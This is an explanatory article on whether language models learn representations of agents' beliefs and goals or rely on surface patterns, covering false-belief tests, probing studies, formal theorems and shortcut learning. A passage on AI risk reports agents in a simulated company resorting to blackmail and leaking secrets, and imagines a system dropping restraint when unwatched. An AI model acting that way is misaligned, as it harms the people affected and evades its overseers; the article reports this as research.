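# Whether language models learn models of agents' beliefs and goals or surface regularities

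## What it means to model an agent's beliefs and goals

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. The large models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT learned to do this from trillions of words. People wrote most of that text, and much of it describes what people wanted, what they believed and what they did as a result. Researchers disagree about what models learn from this training. A model may learn a way to work out what a person will do from what that person believes and wants, or it may learn a very large number of patterns in how such texts usually continue. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. Much of the dispute is about whether language models have this ability, and in what sense.

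### Next-token prediction

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Next-token prediction trains a model to assign high probability to each next token of a text, given the tokens before it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution over next tokens given a context.

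Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that the human author in fact wrote. The size of the error, called the loss, is the negative sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on in the text:

L = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each token adds a term to the loss. The term is zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. If the next word of a children's story is "basket", a model that gave "basket" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 on that word (using natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.15 has a loss of 1.90. An automatic procedure then reduces the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, of which there can be millions to more than a trillion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026)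 explains that during training the model always receives the true token before it makes the next prediction, whatever it had predicted. Nobody labels the text, and the formula has no term for beliefs, goals or people, so any representation of a character's mind that arises at this stage does so because it makes some tokens easier to predict.

Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. Later training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

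The stages of training need to be distinguished, because what a model can learn by predicting human text is a question about pretraining, while most of the models that people test have been through all of them. A chat model's good answers may therefore reflect an ability gained at any stage, and a base model may answer badly only because it lacks practice in giving answers in the form the test requires. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.09 as a base model and 0.94 after instruction tuning on a question about what one character thinks another believes, but it does not conclude that base models lack the underlying computation.

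### Sally, Anne and the window

The standard way to ask about belief is a false-belief test, which consists of a story about a character who has not learned of a change and a question about what that character believes or will do. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 to study children, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith created the best-known version two years later. In that version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the ball to a box. The question is where Sally will look when she comes back and wants to play with the ball.

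Sally will look in the basket, since she has no way of knowing about the box. To test a language model, the experimenter gives it the sentence "Sally looks for the ball in the …" and compares the probabilities of "basket" and "box". In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) subtract the log probability of the second place from that of the first, so a positive number means that the model gives a higher probability to the place where the character left the object. The training loss is made up of the same log probabilities, so the test is ordinary next-token prediction.

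Two different learners would answer "basket". One has an agent model, which derives what someone will do from that person's beliefs, goals and situation. Sally saw the ball go into the basket and has seen nothing since, so she believes it is there. She wants the ball, and people go where they believe the thing they want is, so she will go to the basket. The other learner has picked up a surface regularity, a pattern in text that predicts what usually follows without representing why. Here the pattern is that, in stories like this one, the character who comes back looks where she left the thing. Researchers also call a surface regularity a shortcut when it produces right answers on a test.

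If Sally leaves the room but watches through a window as Anne moves the ball from the basket to the box, the learner with the agent model changes its answer to "box", because Sally still wants the ball and now believes it is there. The learner with the regularity still answers "basket", because Sally has still left the room before Anne moves the ball, and it doesn't represent what Sally believes.

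A learner recomputes when it derives a new prediction of behaviour from unchanged goals after the facts or the agent's beliefs change. In the window example, a belief changes. A change in the facts can also require recomputing. If someone has put the basket on a high shelf while Sally was away, a learner that recomputes could predict that she will fetch a chair.

The training loss favours one learner over the other only when the text includes unusual cases in which their predictions differ. Suppose both learners give a probability of 0.95 to the place they favour and 0.05 to the other, and both read a thousand stories about Sally. If she is out of sight in every story, both have an average loss of about 0.05 on the deciding word, and training gives no reason to prefer either. If she watches through a window in ten of the stories, the learner with the regularity averages 0.08 and the learner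 with the agent model stays at 0.05. This gap is small and concerns a single word in each story. Much of the theoretical argument is about whether such gaps, added up over trillions of tokens, are enough to produce agent models.

Changing a story once cannot settle whether a language model is modelling a character's beliefs and goals or using stored patterns. A store of patterns can always include another one, such as that a character who "watches" something looks in the last place mentioned. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) illustrate this with a program that looks up products in a table. It gives the same answers as a program that multiplies, for every pair of numbers in the table. The two definitions concern how an answer is produced. Changed stories provide evidence about this, and the evidence is stronger when the case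 is less likely to have been stored beforehand.

### The parts of an agent model

Andreas uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention account to describe what an agent model would have to contain. An agent's beliefs are a probability distribution over possible current states of the world, and its desires are a ranking or weighting of possible future states. The agent forms intentions from its beliefs and desires. Those intentions lead to actions, which change the world and bring new observations that update the beliefs. A neural network may have no part labeled "belief", so Andreas offers a looser test. A component of the system's state counts as a belief if it carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and as a desire if it is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does.

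An agent model also runs backwards. Since beliefs and goals guide actions, an observer can infer them from actions, and *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) builds on a family of cognitive models that do this with Bayes' rule:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Sally saw Anne move the ball to the box. Sally goes to the box 90% of the time if she saw the move and 10% of the time if she didn't. An observer who sees her go to the box should then infer a 90% chance that she saw the move. A learner whose only relevant knowledge is that returning characters look where they left things can't make this inference without a separate pattern for inferring what characters saw from where they go.

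A machine need not reason about others the way people do to have an agent model, and psychologists disagree about how people do it. On one theory, people apply a kind of folk psychology to others. On another, they imagine themselves in the other person's place, and some researchers think people do both. Either procedure would count as an agent model in the sense used here, since either predicts Sally's behaviour from her beliefs and goals.

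### Four claims about belief in language models

Saying that a language model "has theory of mind" can mean that its answers vary with a character's beliefs, that it represents those beliefs internally, that it uses them to predict or choose actions, or that it does so in situations unlike those in its training data. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude that another is true.

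Whether a model's answers vary with a character's beliefs is a question about behaviour, which anyone can test by giving the model text and reading its output. Trott and colleagues test it with versions of each story in which the character is either present or absent when an object moves, and they balance which location is mentioned first and which last. This rules out a few crude patterns, but it doesn't show how the models work internally, even for the 14 of 41 openly available models whose probabilities shifted reliably. Hu and colleagues compare the situation with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, and the robot would pass without recognising anything.

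Showing that the model represents the character's beliefs requires evidence from inside the network. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. In Sally's case, the probe should recover where she thinks the ball is separately from where it actually is. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading off a solution already in the network, and that the model may not use the information a probe can recover when it writes.

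To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers need to change its internal activations during a run and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. If they shift the encoded belief from basket to box, the completion should shift from "basket" to "box". Even if it does, the model might use the belief only to predict what Sally will do, and not to choose what to do itself. A model that assists Sally should tell her that the ball is in the box because it predicts that she will go to the basket, but it could make that prediction correctly and still not tell her.

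Models are hardest to test in circumstances unlike their training data, partly because companies seldom publish what their commercial models were trained on. A model might represent and use Sally's belief in every story of a familiar kind, but rely on a surface pattern when she learns from a security camera that the object has been moved. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar distinction for world models, which are internal representations of the states of a domain and the rules by which they change. A network has a world model in their weak sense if a probe can recover the state of the domain from its activations. The strong sense also requires a single coherent model that affects the output and carries over to new situations. Recomputing an agent's belief in unfamiliar circumstances requires something like a world model in the strong sense.

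Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the people who wrote a text or appear in it, and that these representations then shape the text the model produces. He says explicitly that the evidence he surveys concerns narrow parts of belief and desire. A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that a language model would work out an agent's beliefs and goals anew in a situation nobody had written about.

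### Modelling an agent and being one

A program can predict where Sally will search for the ball without wanting the ball or anything else. Andreas asks whether a language model as a whole is an agent with intentions to communicate, and answers "clearly not" for a toy model trained on the writings of authors who contradict one another. Web text also comes from people who disagree with each other, so there is no reason to expect a model trained on it to hold one belief about a disputed matter. The beliefs belong to whichever author or character the model is predicting at the moment. Conversely, a robot vacuum cleaner pursues a goal, in a modest sense, without modeling anybody's mind.

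The separation between modeling an agent's beliefs and goals and having them is less clean in practice. Given the right context, a language model can produce text as a particular agent would, and Andreas grants that it then has beliefs and goals in the same sense as a robot's planning software. Later training gives a model one fairly constant character, and developers increasingly connect models to tools that let them send messages or run code. The system can then take the actions that the model predicts a person would take.

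The question matters for AI risk because it bears on restraint, which means forgoing a gain, such as money or power, that one could take. People's restraint may depend on circumstances such as being watched or needing other people's help later. A system that had only learned the regularity that trusted people leave the money alone might keep leaving it alone in any situation that looked familiar. A system that recomputes its conduct from the goals might abandon that restraint once nobody was watching and it needed nobody's help. The same ability would also let it serve people's wishes in situations that nobody foresaw. Van Duijn and colleagues describe misconduct under changed circumstances in a simulated company, where AI agents received harmless business goals and then came under pressure from conflicting ones. Models from every developer in the experiment sometimes resorted to acts such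 as blackmail or leaking secrets, though they had scored well on ordinary safety evaluations. The result doesn't show whether any of them had recomputed their conduct from goals.

### The main views

One main view, which Andreas defends in a guarded form, is that predicting what people write requires inferring what they believe and want, so training on text builds at least partial models of agents. The opposing view, which Emily Bender and colleagues summed up in 2021 in the phrase "stochastic parrots", is that language models join linguistic forms together according to their probabilities, and that their apparent grasp of beliefs is a large stock of surface regularities. Several positions lie between the two. Keller and Eisenmann hold that cognitive capacities come in degrees, so a model that fails on some changed story does not necessarily lack the capacity altogether. Van Duijn and colleagues'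 conclusions about world models suggest that a model's grasp of people would be coherent where the training text covers the possibilities densely, but sketchy and partly inconsistent elsewhere. They also raise the possibility that models contain the relevant knowledge about minds but use it only when a text looks like a theory-of-mind problem.

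## The case that predicting text builds models of agents

People write reviews, letters and forum posts to get something they want, and what they write depends on what they believe. A reader who could infer those beliefs and goals from the first half of a letter could better predict the second half. The case for agent models is that a network trained to predict text will learn to make the same inferences because they lower its loss.

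### Text as a sample from agents

The two claims that Andreas makes, that models partly infer the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text and that these inferences shape what they write, rest on a picture of how a collection of text comes about. He writes it as three random draws, each marked by the sign ~:

(B, D) ~ p_agent(B, D)

I ~ p_intention(I | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(U | I)

First comes a person with beliefs B and desires D. That person forms an intention I to tell others something that serves those desires, and then puts the intention into words, the utterance U. A training set holds only the utterances. A language model therefore learns to approximate the distribution that remains after summing over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led to each utterance:

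p(U) = Σ p_utterance(U | I) × p_intention(I | B, D) × p_agent(B, D)

A model could predict common phrases from a record of how often each one occurs, without computing p(U) this way. The argument is stronger for text that is rare or new. Andreas imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and by chance picks "sentient" as the next word. To continue plausibly, it must predict what else a person with this belief would believe, though few such people contributed to the training data. He expects models to develop internal variables resembling B, D and I for the same reason that they develop representations of grammar, which is also unlabeled in the training data.

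Andreas also tried a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and added that Pat is wrong. The usual demonstration uses a feather, so the story differs at least slightly from the textbook version. But this is a single pair of samples, and the same model wrote a contradictory passage in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before his mother died, yet she always made it for him as a child. Andreas interprets such lapses as failures to infer a coherent author or to use that inference, and they show at least that the model does this unreliably.

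### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Real text comes with no record of what its authors believed, so Andreas built a toy world in which he knew. Three types of author write an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists propositions that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without bylines, each ten propositions long, with the three author types equally common. He then trained a small LSTM on them, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers, forward from each token to the next.

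When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while only an O-type author could have written the remaining 36%. The articles constantly contradicted one another, but most were internally consistent, as real authors' articles were. A linear probe he trained on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles.

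That is probably close to the highest accuracy possible. If each proposition takes up one token, the two sets don't overlap and O-type authors draw evenly from both, then one in sixteen O-type authors will begin with five propositions from the same set. A perfect guesser would mistake those authors for A-types or B-types, and so would be right about 97.9% of the time.

To test the second claim, Andreas set the network's initial hidden state to the average of its states on A-type articles. Of the propositions the network then generated, 89% were A-type and the rest were O-type. So the variable that the probe detects also affects what the network generates.

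The experiment shows that next-token prediction alone can produce an internal variable for who is writing. It is weaker evidence for an agent model, because the authors in the experiment have beliefs but no desires, and they only recite. A learner of surface regularities would also benefit from sorting articles into three clusters, and one could describe the network's variable as a label for the cluster just as well as for the author. The task does not require the network to work out what an A-type author would say about a matter outside the list.

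### A neuron for sentiment

Product reviews resemble the toy encyclopedia in that reviewers contradict each other about whether a product is good, but each review is mostly consistent. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one character at a time, without the star ratings. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's hidden state to sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, and found that a single unit accounted for nearly all of the classifier's accuracy. A threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

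The unit also controlled the network's writing. The network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" when the researchers fixed the unit's value at the positive end, and complaints about blank packages and broken products when they fixed it at the negative end, though some of the negative reviews included a friendly sentence. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the company's announcement of the work, says the researchers were very surprised, and conjectures that large networks that predict the next step of their input will generally make such discoveries.

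Andreas counts the unit as a representation of communicative intention, since a reviewer sets out to praise or to complain. The unit's accuracy is weak evidence for this, because an earlier classifier that relied on short word sequences reached 91.87% on the same film reviews, which suggests that phrases alone reveal sentiment quite well. That classifier learned from labelled reviews, however, while the unit arose without labels. The unit's control over the generated text is better evidence, because it shows that the network represented many such phrases with one variable and used that variable when writing. The variable also depended on the kind of text the network was trained on. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the network's full representation reached 95.22%, slightly below a linear classifier that used common word sequences, and Radford and colleagues suggest that product reviews had taught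 the network little about hospitality or location.

Andreas's evidence about beliefs comes from work that used probes and interventions to study what larger models represent about the objects in a story. His evidence about desires comes from a model's answers to questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans chose because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. The model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts included any facts about the questions. The model apparently distinguished true answers from popular ones to some extent, and its choice between them depended on the author it was imitating. The experiment doesn't show whether the model inferred the author's goal of telling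 the truth or relied on the tendency of professors' prose and correct answers to occur together in text.

### Why the best predictor tracks hidden causes

These experiments show that training sometimes produces variables for hidden causes, and there is also an argument that it must, at least in the limit. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the sentiment paper, has said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues call this kind of intuition natural but not formal, and make it precise with computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of optimal prediction.

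They assume that the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A predictor may know this rule perfectly and still not know where in the cycle it has started reading. It has to keep a probability for each hidden state and revise these probabilities as tokens arrive. If η is the list of probabilities and x the token that has just appeared, the revised list is

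η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving, for each pair of states, the probability that the source emits x while moving from the first to the second, and 1 is a column of ones. The update is Bayes' rule, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Shai and colleagues call η a belief state, meaning an ideal observer's uncertainty about the source, not what a character such as Sally believes.

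Suppose the predictor has read "01". The random digit must come next, so the chance of a 0 is one half. Now suppose it has read "10". Either the 0 was the random digit and a fixed 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random digit and a fixed 1 comes next. These are equally likely, so the chance of a 0 is again one half. But the token after that is certainly a 0 if the predictor has read "01", and a 0 only a quarter of the time if it has read "10". A predictor that treated the two strings as the same, because they give the same odds for the next token, would therefore predict the later token less accurately than one that kept them distinct.

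In general, a model that predicts every next token as well as possible must distinguish any two histories that imply different futures. This follows strictly for a recurrent network such as an LSTM, because it carries only its hidden state forward. Today's language models are transformers, which can look back at all the earlier tokens, and Shai and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test in transformers.

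Researchers trained small transformers on hidden Markov models and looked for the belief states in the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. For a source with three hidden states, the theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from 64 activations recovered the fractal, which emerged gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which context. A second source emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical probabilities for the next token. The distances between the transformer's internal representations followed the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token probabilities much less (R² = 0.31). The transformer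 had therefore kept information about tokens beyond the next one, although training rewarded only next-token prediction.

Shai and colleagues suggest extending the theory to the people whose writing appears in the training data. Each person would be a separate component of the source. As in the encyclopedia problem, the model would have to infer from the context who is writing, but it would also have to infer that person's state, which can change.

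Much of the argument is weaker for real language models. The sources in the experiments had three to five hidden states and emitted two or three different tokens. Natural language would have more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model could only represent them in compressed form. The theory doesn't yet specify what survives the compression. A finite network should be most likely to drop the distinctions that reduce its loss the least. Whether Sally left the room or watched through the window may well be one of these, since it seldom affects the text.

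The theory also doesn't determine the form of the hidden states. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, and optimal prediction only requires separating histories that lead to different text. A predictor therefore need not distinguish two states of mind that always produce the same words, or have separate components for beliefs and goals. Optimal prediction on the training data also doesn't determine what happens in contexts that the source never produces, which are the contexts where recomputing matters. Shai and colleagues found belief states but did not test whether the network reaches them by anything like Bayesian updating.

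Training may also fail to find the best predictor that a network could implement. Andreas notes that learning hidden variables from unlabelled data is notoriously hard and often yields the wrong ones. He adds that working out how an agent would pursue a goal can take a branching search of unlimited length, while a network does a fixed amount of computation per token. Reasoning models ease this second problem by writing out intermediate steps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) addresses the first by also training the transformer to predict its own later internal states, and reports more compact representations that generalise better. If that result holds, ordinary next-token training leaves some hidden structure unlearned.

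### Theorems about robust and general agents

Another kind of formal argument derives what a system must contain from what it can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision from some observations and receives a score. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable one. They then apply local interventions to the environment, each altering one variable without regard to the others, for instance by fixing its value. Their main theorem is that if regret stays low under all such interventions and mixtures of them, an approximate causal model of the environment can be reconstructed from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that affects the score. Its errors shrink to zero as regret does, although it may miss weak causal links when the agent is imperfect.

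Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. In Sally's case, the variables would include where the ball is, what she saw, what she believes and where she goes. A predictor that stayed accurate under any change to these variables would have to encode how her belief depends on what she saw and how her actions depend on her belief, which is most of what a model of an agent contains.

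Next-token training seems to meet two of the theorem's technical premises. The first is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment, and a model's guess during training has no effect on the text that follows. The second is that the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, which is clearly true of prediction. The remaining premise is that the agent has low regret under every local intervention on every relevant variable, including hidden ones such as Sally's belief. The theorem implies that an agent this robust has an internal model, but it doesn't show that language models are this robust. Nobody has shown that they are, and this is the question in dispute.

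Training data can also make the premise impossible to satisfy. If two things always occur together in the data, their joint frequencies generally don't determine which causes which, and Richens and Everitt stress that no agent can learn a causal model that its data leave undetermined. Text is better than most data for learning causes, since people write down experiments and explanations as well as coincidences. It is unknown how much this helps with the causes of human behaviour.

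Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the changes to the environment and vary the agent's goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Any state must be reachable from any other. The agent receives goals that are sequences of up to n steps, and for each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. One can then extract an estimate of each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

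√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent either-or goals, such as "the lever opens the door at most 30 times in 100 pulls" or "the lever opens the door more than 30 times in 100 pulls". A competent agent will pursue whichever is more likely. As the threshold changes, the number at which the agent switches shows its estimate of how often the lever works. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the extraction worked well even for agents that failed completely at some goals.

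A language model doesn't fit this theorem neatly either. The mental states of the people in a text are hidden, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. An agent can also fail to learn rare transitions, because the bound allows large relative errors in small probabilities. Richens and colleagues also prove a second theorem, for myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Next-token training looks myopic in this sense, since it scores each token separately. The comparison isn't exact, because a language model outputs probabilities and the myopic agent outputs only a choice. But those probabilities are about text, and the question here is about the world behind the text. Models trained further to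 carry out long tasks come closer to meeting the first theorem's premises, but any world model they contain may come from that later training rather than from predicting text.

A deeper difficulty is that both theorems show only that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model. A table listing the right action for every goal would also pass this test, just as the multiplication table in Hu, Sosa and Ullman's example gives every right product. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems help with the stricter question of how an agent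 produces its answers mainly by making the table implausible, because a table that covered every change of circumstances would be far too large for a network to store.

### Simulators

In 2022, contributors to online forums about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, began to describe language models as simulators. By this they meant models that have learned from data by prediction alone and can continue from any starting point by adding one predicted token after another. They called the characters and processes in the resulting text simulacra. A simulator relates to its simulacra as the laws of physics relate to the things that obey them. Physics has no goals, though it governs animals that do. Similarly, a language model can produce a scheming villain and his honest opponent in one scene without favouring either. The forum writers generalise this as the prediction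 orthogonality thesis, which states that a predictor can simulate agents pursuing any goals with any degree of competence that the model's own ability allows.

This picture explains why a model's apparent beliefs change with the prompt and how later training could produce a fairly stable assistant. The Astral Codex Ten essay *janus simulators* relays the suggestion that ChatGPT is a simulator playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant.

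The simulators account makes a stronger prediction than Andreas does about new situations. Someone who has inferred the laws of motion from some trajectories can compute others that nobody has observed. Similarly, if training recovers the laws that govern how people and events unfold in text, a model should be able to apply them to starting points that no author has described. The account's proponents raise the main objection themselves, which is that text records only part of what caused its continuation, and several different laws may fit the training text equally well but disagree outside it. On familiar stories, a learner that models agents and one that has stored many regularities would both count as simulators. Critics on the same forums complained that the vocabulary describes what language models do without explaining how they do it. One reading there is that the laws a model learns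 are laws of text, which can sustain a convincing character without any representation of the character's world.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) repeats the older argument, citing Andreas and asserting that a model which accurately anticipates the next turn in a conversation must implicitly reason about the speaker's intent, beliefs and social context. Its experiments compare ways of training models to predict what a person will say next. Human judges preferred responses from models whose training had raised the probability of what people actually said, above all those from a version that treats unobserved thoughts as a hidden variable behind the reply. This is encouraging for realistic simulation of people. The claim that accurate prediction requires reasoning about the speaker is still an assumption, because a preference for one reply over another doesn't show how either model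 produced it.

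## The case for surface regularities, and the views between

Sceptics doubt that predicting text well requires reasoning about the people who wrote it. Some argue that text doesn't contain enough information to recover people's intentions. Others argue that even if it did, training wouldn't make a network recover them, because simpler patterns predict almost as well.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form cannot in principle learn meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent, something outside language that a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e, which a listener does by combining the conventional meaning of the words with knowledge of the situation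 and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Their i corresponds closely to the intention I in Andreas's model of text, which Andreas thinks language models partly recover. Bender and Koller deny that a learner can recover it from text alone.

Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at detecting statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk may go well, since such messages only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can copy B's reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!", and A may accept that.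 Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus fails to help.

When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give far more sensible advice, but this doesn't refute the argument, because developers train them on people's judgments and often on images, and Bender and Koller accept that data beyond form could teach some meaning.

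One of the octopus's two difficulties is that it can't connect words to things, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A language model doesn't need to do this to predict that Sally will look in the basket, because the story, the question and the answer are all words. It needs to represent how seeing, believing, wanting and acting are connected, and text might convey this even to a reader who had never seen a basket.

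The octopus also cannot form and test hypotheses about what A and B intend, and Bender and Koller consider it hopeless to reconstruct intents from forms alone. Andreas's toy encyclopedia is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, though Bender and Koller could reply that the network's variable for author type only sorts articles.

A concession about programming languages further weakens their argument. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then asking it to execute a program. They think it would fail because the code comes without inputs and outputs. But some of that code consists of unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary text has a counterpart to unit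 tests, since stories often describe what someone said and what the listener did next, or what someone believed and where she then went.

The argument is stronger for new situations. People keep forming new intents, so an octopus that relied on memory would have to store infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Bender and Koller grant that memorising might earn high scores on tests where nobody expects perfection. In the bear example, the octopus would have to do something like recompute a reply, because A has a familiar wish to survive but is in unfamiliar circumstances.

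### Why training may settle for shortcuts

Even if text contains information about agents' beliefs and goals, a network may not use it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the pictures could be sorted by shape, position or number of white pixels, and nothing in the training data favoured shape. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the category, because it had learned to sort by position.

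The same thing can happen with stories about Sally. In the earlier example, where she watches through the window in ten stories out of a thousand, the average loss on the deciding word was 0.08 with the regularity and 0.05 with the agent model. A network that starts by giving the basket and the box equal odds has an average loss of 0.69, so learning the regularity achieves about 95% of the improvement that learning the agent model would. Only the ten window stories then still produce large errors, and a second regularity could remove those too.

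Geirhos and colleagues explain that the usual loss function for classification tends to make networks stop learning once they have found a simple predictor, and that the usual training procedure favours simple functions. More data rarely solves the problem because the same coincidences persist, such as grass in most photographs of cows.

Training should push language models beyond shortcuts more than it pushed the star-and-moon network. A classifier can use any feature that predicts its one label, but a language model has to predict every word, so a crude pattern about Sally makes its predictions worse wherever the rest of the story depends on what she believes. For example, if she goes to the box, she may later explain that she saw Anne through the window. Early models still relied on shortcuts, however. BERT, a language model from Google, did well on a test of argument comprehension by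 using cue words such as "not", and fell to chance when researchers balanced the cues.

Theory of mind may be especially open to shortcuts because, as *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) points out, no task unequivocally requires it. One of its examples is a simulation, based on experiments with chimpanzees, in which a subordinate agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent couldn't see it. The subordinate may have represented what the dominant agent saw, but a rule about the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food would have worked equally well. Aru and colleagues do not claim to know which the subordinate learned.

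Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found shortcuts in four of eight popular theory-of-mind datasets. One of the four, Hi-ToM, includes questions such as where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. The answer is nearly always the place where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule ignores Emma and Jack, yet rules of this form answer 95% of the dataset's questions correctly. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on another of the four datasets. Its accuracy on that dataset rose from 49.5% to more than 93%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to less than 33%.

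This is direct evidence that training on stories about belief can teach something other than reasoning about belief. But the extra training used a narrow set of artificial stories, and pretraining text is far more varied. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning on datasets in which they had found no shortcuts, the improvement did carry over to unfamiliar datasets. They also found that questions about intentions were much less prone to shortcuts than questions a model can answer by tracking who was where.

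### Tests with the essential information removed

Researchers can look for shortcuts by removing information that a question depends on and checking how often a model still answers correctly. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, using datasets of questions about passages. They trained some models on passages with randomly assigned questions, and others on real questions with gibberish passages that had the possible answers scattered through them.

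| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 20 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55% | 57% | 30% |
| Who-did-What | 67% | 42% | 52% |
| CNN | 78% | 26% | 38% |
| SQuAD (overlap with the right answer) | 79% | 4% | 15% |

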